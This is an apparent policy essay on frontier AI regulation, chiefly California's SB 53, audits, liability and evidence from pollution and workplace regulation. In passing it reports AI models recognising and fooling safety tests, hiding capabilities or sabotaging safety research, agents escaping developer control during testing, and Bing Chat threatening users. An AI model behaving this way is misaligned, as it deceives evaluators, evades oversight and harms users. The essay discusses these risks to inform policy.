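| Audit before release (*The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*) | Failure to meet an outside standard | The developer shows that the model meets the standard |
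| Federal examiners (ARI) | Failure to meet a federal minimum, or an emergency order | The developer meets the minimum; the government shows severe harm to keep an emergency order in force |
| Permits and liability (Center for AI Policy) | Lack of a permit | The developer qualifies for the permit; courts deal with harm afterwards |
| Halt on superintelligence (Dickens) | Any attempt to build it | Whoever wants to build it shows that it is safe |

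The best practical argument for writing a test into law is that the federal government already blocks models without one. ARI claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has criticised one government intervention as improvised, legally questionable and lacking due process for the company. A published standard would at least tell developers what they had to achieve and give the public some way to judge whether officials had applied it fairly.

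### Where the demands conflict

A legislature could not adopt the whole list because some of the proposals conflict. Campos and Dickens would stop a developer that cannot demonstrate safety, while New York's 2025 bill would have left it to the state to show that a release was unreasonable. A model whose danger is unknown would therefore be blocked under Campos and Dickens's proposal but allowed under the New York bill.

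ARI's plan uses both approaches. If the government and a developer disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, the work would stop until they settle the dispute. But an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This would protect developers from arbitrary officials, but it would also make the emergency power weakest when the evidence is poor.

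Advocates of testing also disagree with Campos and Dickens about what a passed test means. Campos regards a dangerous capability as a symptom of risk. A model that fails to help examiners with one weapon might still help with another, or a foreign government might steal the model. Dickens adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, that companies can optimise for the tests, and that a superhuman system could probably fool its examiners. If he is right, a certificate could falsely reassure people about the systems he fears most. He still counts government tests of dangerous capabilities among the better of the modest measures available, because they show policymakers and the public what models can do.

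Government examinations also create a conflict over liability. If a model passes one and then helps someone cause $5 billion of damage, the developer will argue that it did everything the state asked. Under ARI's plan, no examination ever gives a developer immunity. Developers will find it unfair to pay for a risk that the government had accepted, but immunity would weaken their financial incentive to do more than pass.

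An outcome rule seems to avoid these problems, because the company either achieved the result or did not. Reed and colleagues found some support for this in data protection law. When an automated scoring system at the Dutch tax authority wrongly marked thousands of people as suspected fraudsters, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch regulator rejected that argument.

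But outcome rules soften in practice, according to the same paper. Regulators publish guidance, and a company that follows it can often expect lenient treatment. They also find it hard to justify heavy penalties for an isolated failure when a company had good systems in place. The company therefore owes something closer to "due diligence", which is stricter than ordinary care but well short of a guarantee. A regulator judging diligence would want the same records as a court judging a duty of care, so an outcome rule for frontier AI could bring back much of the documentation its supporters had hoped to avoid.

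### Does a weak framework make the duty useless?

The critics have good evidence that many frameworks are weak, but this does not show that requiring one is useless. Suppose a model has a 1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe, and its developer's framework reduces that to 0.9%. If the acceptable limit were one in 10,000, the remaining chance would still be 90 times the limit, but the framework would have removed a tenth of a very serious risk.

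To show that the duty achieves nothing, a critic would need to compare what companies do under it with what they would have done without it. Scores for frameworks or statutes don't make that comparison. Dickens considers the companies' frameworks woefully inadequate to prevent human extinction, but still calls mandatory publication a minor win because it might make companies marginally safer and lets outsiders press them to improve.

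The safety-side critics have a better argument, that a weak law can do harm. Campos feared that policymakers would be unable to tell an ambitious scaling policy from a weak one and would choose the weak one, because companies would present it as a way to get safety without giving anything up. Dickens describes "regulation fatigue", where politicians feel that they have already dealt with AI and see no need for more rules. Advocates also have limited time, so working on a modest bill leaves them less time for a stronger one.

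Supporters of the first step expect the opposite effect. *RSPs are pauses done right*, by an Anthropic employee, argued that enacting good scaling policies was "basically necessary as a first step". A reader who replied to Campos agreed that current policies were insufficient but thought that enacting them would make better laws easier to pass. The reader expected legislators to get many more chances to act as AI became more important to the economy. Campos thought the risks would become severe very soon, so a weak first law might be the only one that mattered. They disagreed mostly about how much time was left, and only a little about the quality of the policies.

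Nobody has strong evidence about which effect is larger. Dickens looked for research on whether small reforms lead to bigger ones and found the results inconclusive. The most rigorous relevant study he found is a 1983 review of the "foot-in-the-door" effect, the idea that agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a large one. Its results were mixed, and a legislature is not much like a person answering a request.

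The record on frontier AI regulation is short. Illinois required audits only after California had settled for disclosure. That fits the first-step theory, but Illinois might have required them anyway.

### Who would still vote for the weaker law

Most of these critics would have voted for SB 53. ARI calls it "a good first step", and its federal plan calls the state laws "necessary steps". *California's Disclosure Gambit* calls the law "a start, but not the destination". Hamid Ekbia, who directs an AI policy institute at Syracuse University, thinks SB 53 leaves too much to whistleblowers, but *California's AI Transparency Law 'Best We Could Hope For' in Current Climate* (Munoz, 2025) quotes him as saying that in an anti-regulatory climate it may be "the best that we could hope for". Dickens would prefer to work on stronger measures, but sees no downside to publicly supporting SB 53, because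 it was not competing with a stronger bill.

Campos was less willing to compromise in 2023. On whether governments should enact scaling policies, he said: "An extremely ambitious version yes; the misleading version, no." He wanted companies' scaling policies to state that they were not suitable as public policy.

A weak federal law that overrides state laws gets much less support, even from people who liked SB 53. The coalition that wrote to the Senate asked Congress to set minimum standards and let states go further. ARI's plan would do this by letting federal compliance count as meeting a state requirement only where the federal rule is at least as protective.

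This became a practical question in October 2026, when Politico reported that Anthropic was showing lawmakers a draft federal bill. According to CNA, the bill would require independent evaluations and let a federal judge suspend a model that posed certain imminent catastrophic risks. It would also override some state laws and bar the rest of the federal government from suspending a model. Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments".

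Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than a rival House bill. Mowshowitz, who said he had not yet read the full text, was much harsher in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that it was "not obvious this makes us safer than doing nothing", even if the alternative was no law at any level of government. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that the bill arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today, which is one reason Mowshowitz might be right. Hashim also fears that passing it would forestall stronger regulation.

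SB 53 posed less of both dangers, because it took no emergency power from the federal government and left other states free to require more.

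## The case for keeping documentation duties and enforcing them

Defenders of laws like SB 53 think a safety document can change how a company behaves, even if the company wrote it, because the law attaches consequences to the document's contents. If a duty achieves little, they first ask whether anyone has enforced it.

### How a document could bind a company

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, OpenAI's release of a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex became an early test of the state's power to enforce a company's published promises. The model was the first that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company's framework calls for special safeguards on such models, to stop them from deceiving their developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they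 can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only to a high-risk model that could also work on its own for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do so, but admitted that it had no definitive way to tell and relied on proxy tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

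Before 2026, this argument would have been only about OpenAI's reputation, but under SB 53 OpenAI could also owe the state up to $1 million per violation. The possible penalty gives a company a reason to reread its framework before each release. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but it is an open question whether they would interpret a safety framework the same way.

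The ban on false statements lets the state penalize a company for describing a test it never ran. That is much easier to prove than the inadequacy of a safeguard, which requires winning a technical argument on which experts may disagree. However, legislators weakened the deterrent before they passed the bill by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

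California also has a general law against deceptive business practices, which Attorney General Rob Bonta used in November 2026 to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. IBTimes UK's *California sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. A company spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

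a16z could fairly cite the suit as evidence that existing law reaches AI companies. But the Unfair Competition Law's penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state's demands for court-ordered changes and the surrender of profits are a much larger threat.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had acknowledged more than 80 to investigators, according to the state's complaint. If the figures are right, investigators with legal powers learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did, though they began asking only after an attack. SB 53's narrow reporting duty probably did not cover most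 of these incidents, so the gap is a better argument for widening the duty than for leaving it as it is.

A published framework also gives employees something specific to report. An engineer may struggle to persuade a prosecutor that a model is dangerous, but if the company skipped a hacking test it had promised, the engineer can point to the promise in the framework. SB 53 protects employees in both situations, and National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that whistleblowers can bring their own lawsuits.

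The law depends on this protection because it relies heavily on insiders to reveal violations. Insiders may stay silent because they own shares in the company or fear for their careers. They also have little to report if the framework is so vague that no decision could breach it.

Courts could also use the documents, even in cases unrelated to SB 53. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* suggests that published policies may help judges and juries decide what counts as "reasonable care" in AI development. Suppose four developers publish tests of whether their models can help someone make a dangerous virus, and a fifth runs no such test. If someone uses the fifth developer's model to make such a virus, the victims' lawyers can ask why the developer didn't test for this risk as its competitors did.

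In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) want legislatures to explicitly empower courts to make this comparison. None of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed had done so by February 2025. They also explain why companies will not create a good record voluntarily. Lawyers commonly advise companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could show an engineer's worried email to a jury. If the law requires the company to write the danger down, the company's safest course is to deal with it.

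Comparison helps only if at least one company sets a good example. If all five developers have weak frameworks, a careless company can defend itself by showing that it did what everyone else did.

### Rules that produce evidence

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that California's approach to AI had to be based on empirical evidence. Casper and colleagues think this demand can be self-defeating, because companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it, so other developers could not learn from them. Industries facing regulation have also used calls for more evidence to delay it. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

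The paper distinguishes rules on what developers may do with their systems from rules on how they go about it, such as documentation duties. Scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to delay a ban, since legislators might ban the wrong thing, but it is a reason to hurry with a duty to assess and report, because the reports reduce the uncertainty. The paper lists 15 goals for laws of this kind, including model registration, internal and independent risk assessments, monitoring after release and incident reports. SB 53, which California enacted seven months later, requires versions of several of them, but not independent assessments.

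An opponent of regulation might worry that the reports will be used to argue for stricter rules. Casper and colleagues accept that this could happen, but they argue that if stricter rules follow, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. This is a good answer to someone who is unsure how dangerous AI is, but it will not reassure a company that expects legislators to overreact to whatever they read.

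They also recognise the danger of box-ticking. Two of their goals, publishing the documents and letting courts compare them, exist mainly to stop companies from treating the rest as a formality. Their argument therefore mainly supports documents that outsiders examine.

California followed much the same reasoning. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned an expert group that included Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher who had opposed the bill. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), bases its principles on "trust but verify". According to Transformer, its recommendations mostly resembled the policies Newsom had just vetoed, except that the group did not seriously discuss legal liability. In July 2025, Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, expanded SB 53 to follow the report, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark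 Transparency Measure*.

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on carrying out the law, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, explains both halves of the phrase. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management because they have much of the technical expertise. In return, companies disclose the evidence behind their choices, and government bodies check it.

Wiener's bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but its sponsors dropped that requirement in the final weeks. Transformer concluded that enforcement would rely more on trust than on verification. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are more hopeful, but they accept that the result depends on choices California has yet to make, such as how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports officials should review first. A two-page framework would leave the Attorney General with almost nothing to enforce. Singer,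 Ziosi and colleagues also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

The state will have trouble keeping people who can do this work. One of the report's authors has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

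Even if officials learn a lot from the reports, they cannot write tests into the law themselves or even change who it covers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that an earlier draft would have let the Attorney General update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. Under the final version, the state's technology department can recommend changes, but only the legislature can adopt them.

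### Salib's case for the law on offer

Peter Salib, a law professor, is sceptical of AI regulation in general but wants rules on catastrophic risk. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, Salib (2025) asks why people who share that view keep opposing bills that would create such rules. He names Kevin Frazier, who had just criticised New York's RAISE Act, and Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who had objected to state regulation of AI the year before.

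Frazier had four main objections to the June 2025 version of RAISE. Its penalties might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones. The state's attorney general would have limited resources and might use them badly. Words like "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were unclear, and there might not be enough auditors. Salib complains that these objections, which he does not call wrong, could easily be made against any law, since every law contains vague terms, every regulator has a limited budget and every fine hurts a small company more than a large one.

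He also thinks that RAISE and SB 1047 were better than most bills on these points. Both applied only to companies that spent more than about $100 million on training, which few startups can afford. Neither specified which precautions companies had to take. Both barred private lawsuits and capped the penalties.

Salib argued that rejecting such a bill makes sense only if the critic can describe a better one and has reason to believe that Congress will pass it. He saw little prospect of either. The Trump administration opposed AI safety regulation, and he thought most proposed AI laws were terrible. He therefore expected that blocking RAISE would lead to no law or a worse one.

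The three critics also supported a federal ban on state AI laws, to avoid a patchwork of different rules. Salib replied that no state had yet passed a law on catastrophic AI risk, so the first one could not conflict with any other. Other states might copy it, and if they passed incompatible laws instead, Congress could override them later. A ban would take effect immediately and, as drafted, last ten years. Salib considered that far too long, because language models had gone from curiosities to elite programmers in four years.

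Some of this has held up well. New York and Illinois largely copied California's thresholds and reporting duties, and Congress has still not passed a frontier AI law. But a stronger law was closer than he suggested, since Illinois lawmakers passed compulsory audits less than a year after his article.

His argument also works better for RAISE than for SB 53. The version of RAISE he defended required developers to take appropriate precautions against unreasonable risks, as well as to publish a plan. SB 53 does not require those precautions. The box-ticking criticism applies to laws that depend on the quality of paperwork, such as a duty to write a safety framework, but not to a ban on a dangerous ingredient. Defenders therefore cannot answer it only by pointing out that all laws are imperfect. They also need the claims about enforcement, employees and courts.

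Ball came closer to Salib's position on SB 53 than his record suggested. He had been a prominent critic of SB 1047 and then a White House adviser on AI. By September 2025, he was at the Foundation for American Innovation and told Transformer that SB 53 would not do much to calm the public, because most Americans were not asking for disclosures about biological risk. But he added that, especially without federal leadership, "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing." This is weak support, but it shows that someone can oppose liability and state regulation and still see value in a disclosure law. Ball has since moved to OpenAI, according to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. OpenAI was lobbying against the bill when he made the remark.

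### Do weak laws lead to stronger ones?

Salib's argument assumes that passing a weak law does not make a strong one much less likely. Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose that a weak law would remove 2% of the risk of a catastrophe and a strong law would remove 20%, and that there is a 30% chance of getting the strong law if nobody passes the weak one. Waiting then removes 6% of the risk on average. If the weak law passes and the chance of later replacing it with the strong one is *p*, the average reduction is:

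> 2% × (1 − *p*) + 20% × *p*

This equals 6% when *p* is about 22%. The weak law is worth passing unless it cuts the chance of a strong law from 30% to below 22%. If it raises the chance to 40%, the average reduction is 9.2%. But if the weak law does nothing by itself, as some critics believe, passing it is harmful if it lowers the chance of a strong law at all. The dispute over whether documents change behaviour therefore affects how much political risk an advocate should accept.

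Dickens gives reasons why weaker laws could make tougher ones either more or less likely. To enforce the global ban he wants, governments would need to know who was able to build advanced systems, and weaker laws can establish that monitoring. A standards body created for modest purposes could also settle who would oversee companies under tougher rules. Published test results and whistleblower protections make frightening behaviour more likely to come to light, which might persuade a government to act. Legislators who have voted for one AI safety law may also find it easier to vote for another.

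He weighs this against regulation fatigue and the time taken away from campaigns for stronger rules. Campaigners may also confuse people if they ask for a worldwide halt one day and praise a transparency bill the next, though he thinks most people can understand wanting both. He says his arguments for concentrating on stronger rules are far from definitive.

Dickens can think of some weak laws that were followed by strong ones and others that were not. Even where a strong law followed, the weak one may not have caused it, since growing public concern could have produced both. The cause is also uncertain in recent American cases, but they offer some support for the optimists. Mondaq describes SB 53 as a model for the Illinois law, which added audits. Illinois legislators voted in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot explain their decision.

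California also acted on audits. In February 2026, Wiener predicted that audit requirements could return under the state's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). About a year after SB 53, Newsom himself signed two laws that set standards for independent AI audits and create a state registry of auditors, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports. These laws make audits easier to require but do not require them. They also followed a summer of alarming incidents, so SB 53 may deserve little credit for them.

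Bonta agrees in TheWrap's *Rob Bonta* that enforcement by his office could also add momentum to legislation for stronger rules. A trial might help by putting a company's internal records before the public, even if the state lost.

There is also evidence of displacement. In August 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A company could then have used one modest commitment to avoid another. Wiener himself has said that SB 53 would make a good national standard, an idea that Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote its brief to oppose.

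Salib and Dickens both believe AI may soon become far more dangerous, but they draw different lessons from this. Salib is advising people who already have a bill to consider, while Dickens is mostly advising people deciding what to campaign for next. A legislator about to vote on SB 53 could therefore accept both arguments and still vote yes.

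## Whether documentation duties change what companies do

A weak safety law is a better compromise if it reduces some risk by itself, and it is too early to tell whether SB 53 does. But for decades, governments have required companies to write plans and keep records about discrimination, privacy, pollution and food safety, and researchers have studied the effects. The results are mixed and depend heavily on what happens after a company writes the document.

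### How compliance becomes symbolic

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s. The laws banned discrimination but did not spell out what an employer had to do to comply. Employers adopted measures that outsiders could see, such as anti-discrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Personnel managers recommended these to one another as good practice. Judges then began to treat them as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked, so an employer could do well in court even if its grievance procedure almost never upheld a complaint. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman calls this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the companies a law regulates end up shaping what it means.

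Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, suggest that something similar may already be happening in AI. They point out that Ari Waldman, a law professor, found the same pattern in privacy law. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman describes companies that turned broad duties to protect people's data into checklists and paper trails. A completed privacy assessment did not show that the product collected any less data.

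Adding an audit may not help. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argues in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often check an organisation's system for controlling its work instead of the work itself. The organisation learns to keep records that are easy to audit, and the audit reassures the public. At a frontier developer, an auditor might confirm that a safety committee met before every release and kept minutes, without learning whether its decisions were sound.

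Edelman's findings are a problem for people who hope that courts will use published frameworks to hold developers to a standard of reasonable care. If judges treat having a framework as a sign of diligence, careless companies will find it easier to defend themselves. SB 53 offers some protection because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but developers can easily meet that requirement if their frameworks are vague.

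Edelman, Waldman and Power explain how a documentation duty can fail, but they don't show how often it does. Measuring that requires comparing companies that have the duty with similar companies that don't.

### Factories that had to write a plan

The best comparison comes from pollution control. In the 1990s, 14 American states made factories review how they used toxic chemicals and write a plan for using less. This is called management-based regulation, in which a company must plan and document how it manages its risks but chooses what the plan says. SB 53 requires much the same of large frontier developers.

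Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those under the planning laws with those elsewhere. Plants that had to plan made larger cuts in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released. They were also more likely to change their production so that it created less toxic waste. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report from Bennear's earlier work that plants under these laws cut toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants did. Without the plants' starting levels, it is hard to know how large an improvement that was, but it is good evidence that a duty to plan can change what companies do.

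Coglianese and Nash suggest why planning might help. A factory manager may suspect that the plant could use less solvent but never spend the weeks needed to find out how. If the law requires that search and it turns up a way to save money, the company has its own reason to make the change.

This explanation limits how far the result applies to AI. Some safety work helps a developer's business, since better records of what a model did also make faults easier to fix. But a developer that discovers a dangerous capability may have to delay or cancel a release, and planning will not make that profitable. At a conference that Coglianese and Nash summarised, many of the academics and officials doubted that planning alone could make companies invest heavily or change their business strategy. They thought that would take stricter rules.

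Bennear's data also came from the plants' own reports to a federal inventory of releases, so a plant could look cleaner by counting less of what it released. Bennear checked for one version of this problem by testing whether plants under the laws reported fewer chemicals. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures.

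Speakers at the conference also described three other attempts to improve how companies manage their effect on the environment. None legally required companies to write a plan, so they are less relevant to SB 53, but they show how much results can vary.

| Programme | Design and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial customers required suppliers to adopt an environmental management system | Richard Andrews and colleagues surveyed 3,200 plants in four industries and compared plants that had adopted a system under such a requirement with plants that had neither | Managers reported more improvement in energy use, recycling, and spills and leaks, but there was no significant difference elsewhere |
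| Strategic Goals Program, a voluntary federal scheme for metal finishers | Jason Johnston studied a scheme that about 300 firms had joined, with 1992 as the baseline | Firms had reduced their environmental impact, but many of the improvements came before the scheme began in 1998 |
| Clean Charles Initiative, a federal effort to clean up a river in Boston | Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson studied why water quality improved | Water quality improved significantly, and enforcement actions played a major role |

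The metal-finishing study is a warning for anyone tempted to credit SB 53 with safety practices that frontier developers adopted before it existed.

Planning also takes time and money. One person at the conference guessed that the paperwork for a federal rule on chemical accidents took close to 100,000 hours of managers' time each year and cost tens of millions of dollars. Coglianese and Nash want researchers to compare this burden with the benefits, and both with what ordinary regulation would achieve.

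Cary Coglianese has since applied the idea to AI. In *Leashes, Not Guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for regulators to write fixed rules for every use. They would instead require companies to look for risks continually. As evidence from other fields that this can work, they cite Bennear's study and a fall in foodborne illness after governments made food producers plan how to control contamination. They add that good results are "never guaranteed".

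The food example only partly supports pure documentation duties, because some food rules also require a measurable result. American juice rules, for instance, make producers write a safety plan and also treat the juice to reduce the most resistant relevant germs 100,000-fold. A producer can fail the treatment requirement however good its plan is, and SB 53 contains no equivalent requirement.

Coglianese and Lazer conclude in *Management-Based Regulation* that this kind of rule can be effective when companies differ from one another and regulators find results relatively hard to monitor. Frontier AI seems to fit both conditions. Bennear could measure results by counting pounds of chemicals, but a regulator who cannot easily monitor results will also struggle to tell a serious plan from an empty one.

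### Who checks, and who pays the checker

There is stronger evidence that inspections change behaviour. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that the state could have picked but did not. Inspection reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, and the researchers detected no loss of jobs or sales.

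The random selection makes this study better evidence of cause and effect than Bennear's. But it tested visits by inspectors who could look for hazards and penalise employers, so it supports inspection and provides little evidence about what a document achieves without it.

The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so the auditors depended on the companies they were checking. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that auditors routinely recorded pollution just below the legal limit, although the true level was usually higher.

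The researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of the plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of the pollution measurements to check their work. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation in readings. The improvement was modest, but the experiment did not change the pollution limits.

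More inspections do not always improve compliance much. In a second experiment, run alongside the first with the same regulator, Duflo and colleagues doubled the inspection rate for some plants, and compliance rose only slightly. They suspected that the extra inspections, because they were assigned at random, found fewer of the worst polluters than inspections of plants chosen by officials.

None of these studies cleanly separates the effects of penalties, inspections and independent auditors. The Gujarat reform, for example, changed the auditors' pay and checked their work at the same time. Still, the most important condition seems to be that someone independent of the company checks its report against what is actually happening. Gujarat's old system had legal limits, compulsory audits and penalties, but it failed because the regulator received false readings and could not punish violations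 it didn't know about. Penalties matter too, because without them a company can ignore an accurate report.

By this standard, SB 53's lack of routine outside checks is a serious gap. Outside audits would fill it only if auditors were free to displease the companies they audit, which Illinois tries to ensure through rules on auditor independence.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has required audits of some AI hiring software since July 2023, when it began enforcing Local Law 144. An employer that uses software to score or rank job applicants must have an independent auditor compare the software's results by sex and race, and must publish a summary and notify applicants. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish results showing large disparities and keep using the software without breaking this law, though it may be breaking others against discrimination.

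Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators search for these disclosures from 391 employers. In the law's first months, the students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

The other employers may not all have been breaking the law, which covers only software that plays a large enough part in the hiring decision. Employers judge for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider usually can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is violating the law or is exempt.

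New York City did little to check whether companies were complying. The New York State Comptroller's audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the responsible city department relied on complaints and had received only two in two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Relying on complaints was likely to work badly because rejected applicants rarely know whether software was the reason.

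The count shows that a city can pass a disclosure law and get very few disclosures. Opponents of regulation could also cite it as proof that AI audits are an empty formality, but it provides little evidence about whether audits reduce bias, because most of the employers had not posted an audit at all.

SB 53 should do better at getting companies to produce documents. Only a few well-known companies have its heaviest duties, so a missing framework would be easy to spot. It is less clear that these companies will follow their frameworks, because California relies on whistleblowers and the press to expose violations, which is uncomfortably close to waiting for complaints.

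### What staff do with the paperwork

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of people who work on responsible AI in industry, with a cut-off of August 2025. In the older studies, documentation of risks was often missing or depended on a few enthusiasts. In the newer ones, companies have made it routine, and a few count it towards employees' performance targets.

Regulation seems to have contributed to this. Staff often get money or colleagues for safety work by warning managers about the law, including laws not yet in force. In Europe, workers often say they first learned about these issues through data protection rules. So a documentation duty can strengthen the position of employees who already want to do more, even if no regulator reads the document.

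The same review also contains plenty of evidence for the critics. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give this work a lower priority than building products. In several, staff feared that their work was becoming a "check-the-box" exercise because they lacked the time or people to do it properly. Some studies of finance, healthcare and recruitment, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply, found that organisations formally required fairness testing but rarely gave anyone the support or expertise to carry it out, which is almost exactly what Edelman means by symbolic compliance.

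Of the 161 studies behind these findings, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they show how staff feel about documentation much better than they measure whether it prevents harm. Most of the studies did not focus on the generative models that frontier developers build. Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that researchers still need to study. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI.

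Deng and colleagues propose that companies explain the trade-offs they made and show what they did about each risk they found. A company can still answer evasively, but an auditor could check a claim such as "we found this weakness and delayed the release by three weeks to fix it."

*Engaged AI Governance*, by Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), looks at a single company much more closely. In November 2025, eight staff at a startup partnered with a German-based research team spent 90 minutes going through 14 requirements drawn from the European Union's AI Act.

 

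Simon Jarvers was also the startup's AI governance officer, which gave him unusual access but also an interest in the outcome. The company's products were not in the Act's high-risk category, so it was preparing for duties it might face later.

The staff liked some of the requirements. The Act requires automatic logs of what a high-risk system does, and the engineers already wanted logs because customers' descriptions of errors were often incomplete. One piece of software met both needs. Other requirements, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI system, matched what the product already did.

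The developers were much less impressed by formal technical documentation and a formal risk management process. They called the documentation's benefit beyond compliance "negligible". They already looked for risks while testing and reviewing code, and thought a formal process would mainly serve auditors. Both requirements fell in the high-effort, low-impact part of their chart. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers take a duty seriously if they can see how it helps users or their own work, and are likely to treat it superficially if it seems to exist for outside verification.

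The finding is a plausible warning about SB 53, because most of the law's duties produce documents for outsiders. But a workshop with eight people cannot show how a frontier developer with a large safety team would behave. Nor does the finding mean that the state should drop these duties, since Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos themselves write that outsiders need evidence to oversee companies that have their own interests. A test record that bores an engineer may be very useful to an inspector. The risk of box-ticking is greatest when the engineer expects nobody to read the record.

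### SB 53's first year

The duties in California's SB 53 began on 1 January 2026, so the record covers less than a year, and much of it is confidential. The clearest change is in what companies publish. Five large developers had published fuller frameworks by July, but European deadlines were also approaching, so the change cannot all be attributed to the California law.

It is much harder to say whether companies did anything differently. Good evidence would be a test, safeguard or delay that a company introduced because of the law. Companies have little reason to publicize such a change, since it would suggest they had been less careful before. Researchers could at least score the frameworks again using the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues applied in 2025, which would show whether the documents had improved but not whether anyone followed them.

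The best public test of whether a framework binds a company is the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without promised safeguards. OpenAI denies the claim.

Because the framework was public, a small outside group could compare it with a release and accuse OpenAI of a specific violation, as supporters of publication had hoped. But an outsider can do little beyond that. OpenAI says the safeguards did not apply because the model could not work alone for long. To settle the dispute, someone would have to decide what the framework meant and then examine the company's evidence for that claim. The Attorney General's office has not said whether it is doing so.

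California sued OpenAI in November under laws other than SB 53, and the reported claims do not include a violation of the company's framework under that law. SB 53's main penalty therefore remains largely untested.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that California still has basic choices to make about how to carry out the law. The first year's results may therefore understate what the law could achieve with clearer guidance and more determined enforcement. But companies could equally get better at writing frameworks that commit them to very little.

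### Were the summer's break-ins reportable?

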